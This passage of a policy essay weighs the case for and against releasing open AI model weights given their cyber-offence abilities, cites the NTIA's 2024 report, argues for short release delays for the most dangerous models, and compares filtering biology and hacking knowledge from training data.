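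The argument that open weights help defenders resembles Saxe's argument about restricted access. Moonshot says that open weights let more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. A company that can't send its code to an outside server may have no alternative to a model it can run itself. But someone still has to fix the flaws that an inspection finds, and many maintainers already have more reports than they can handle.

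In July 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration's report *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* concluded that the evidence didn't justify restricting open weights. It recommended that the government watch for signs of danger and prepare to act. That was reasonable for the models of the time. GLM-5.3's Chrome exploits are the sort of sign the report had in mind, though they are clearer evidence of a dangerous ability than of additional victims.

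If a developer publishes a model and the danger proves real, nobody can undo the release. If a government instead delays the model for three months and the danger proves imaginary, the developer can publish it then, and users have lost three months. When the evidence is uncertain, this difference favours a short delay for the most dangerous models. It doesn't favour a permanent ban, because the evidence will improve and other developers will eventually publish something similar.

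The drawbacks of filtering also depend on the subject. Filtering dangerous biology from training data took less than 1% of the computation in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment and left the models' other abilities intact, so requiring it would burden developers little and most users hardly at all, though some biologists who study dangerous pathogens would need a different model. Filtering out hacking skill is harder to justify because it removes help that defenders want and, according to Moonshot's figures, leaves attackers with most of what they had.
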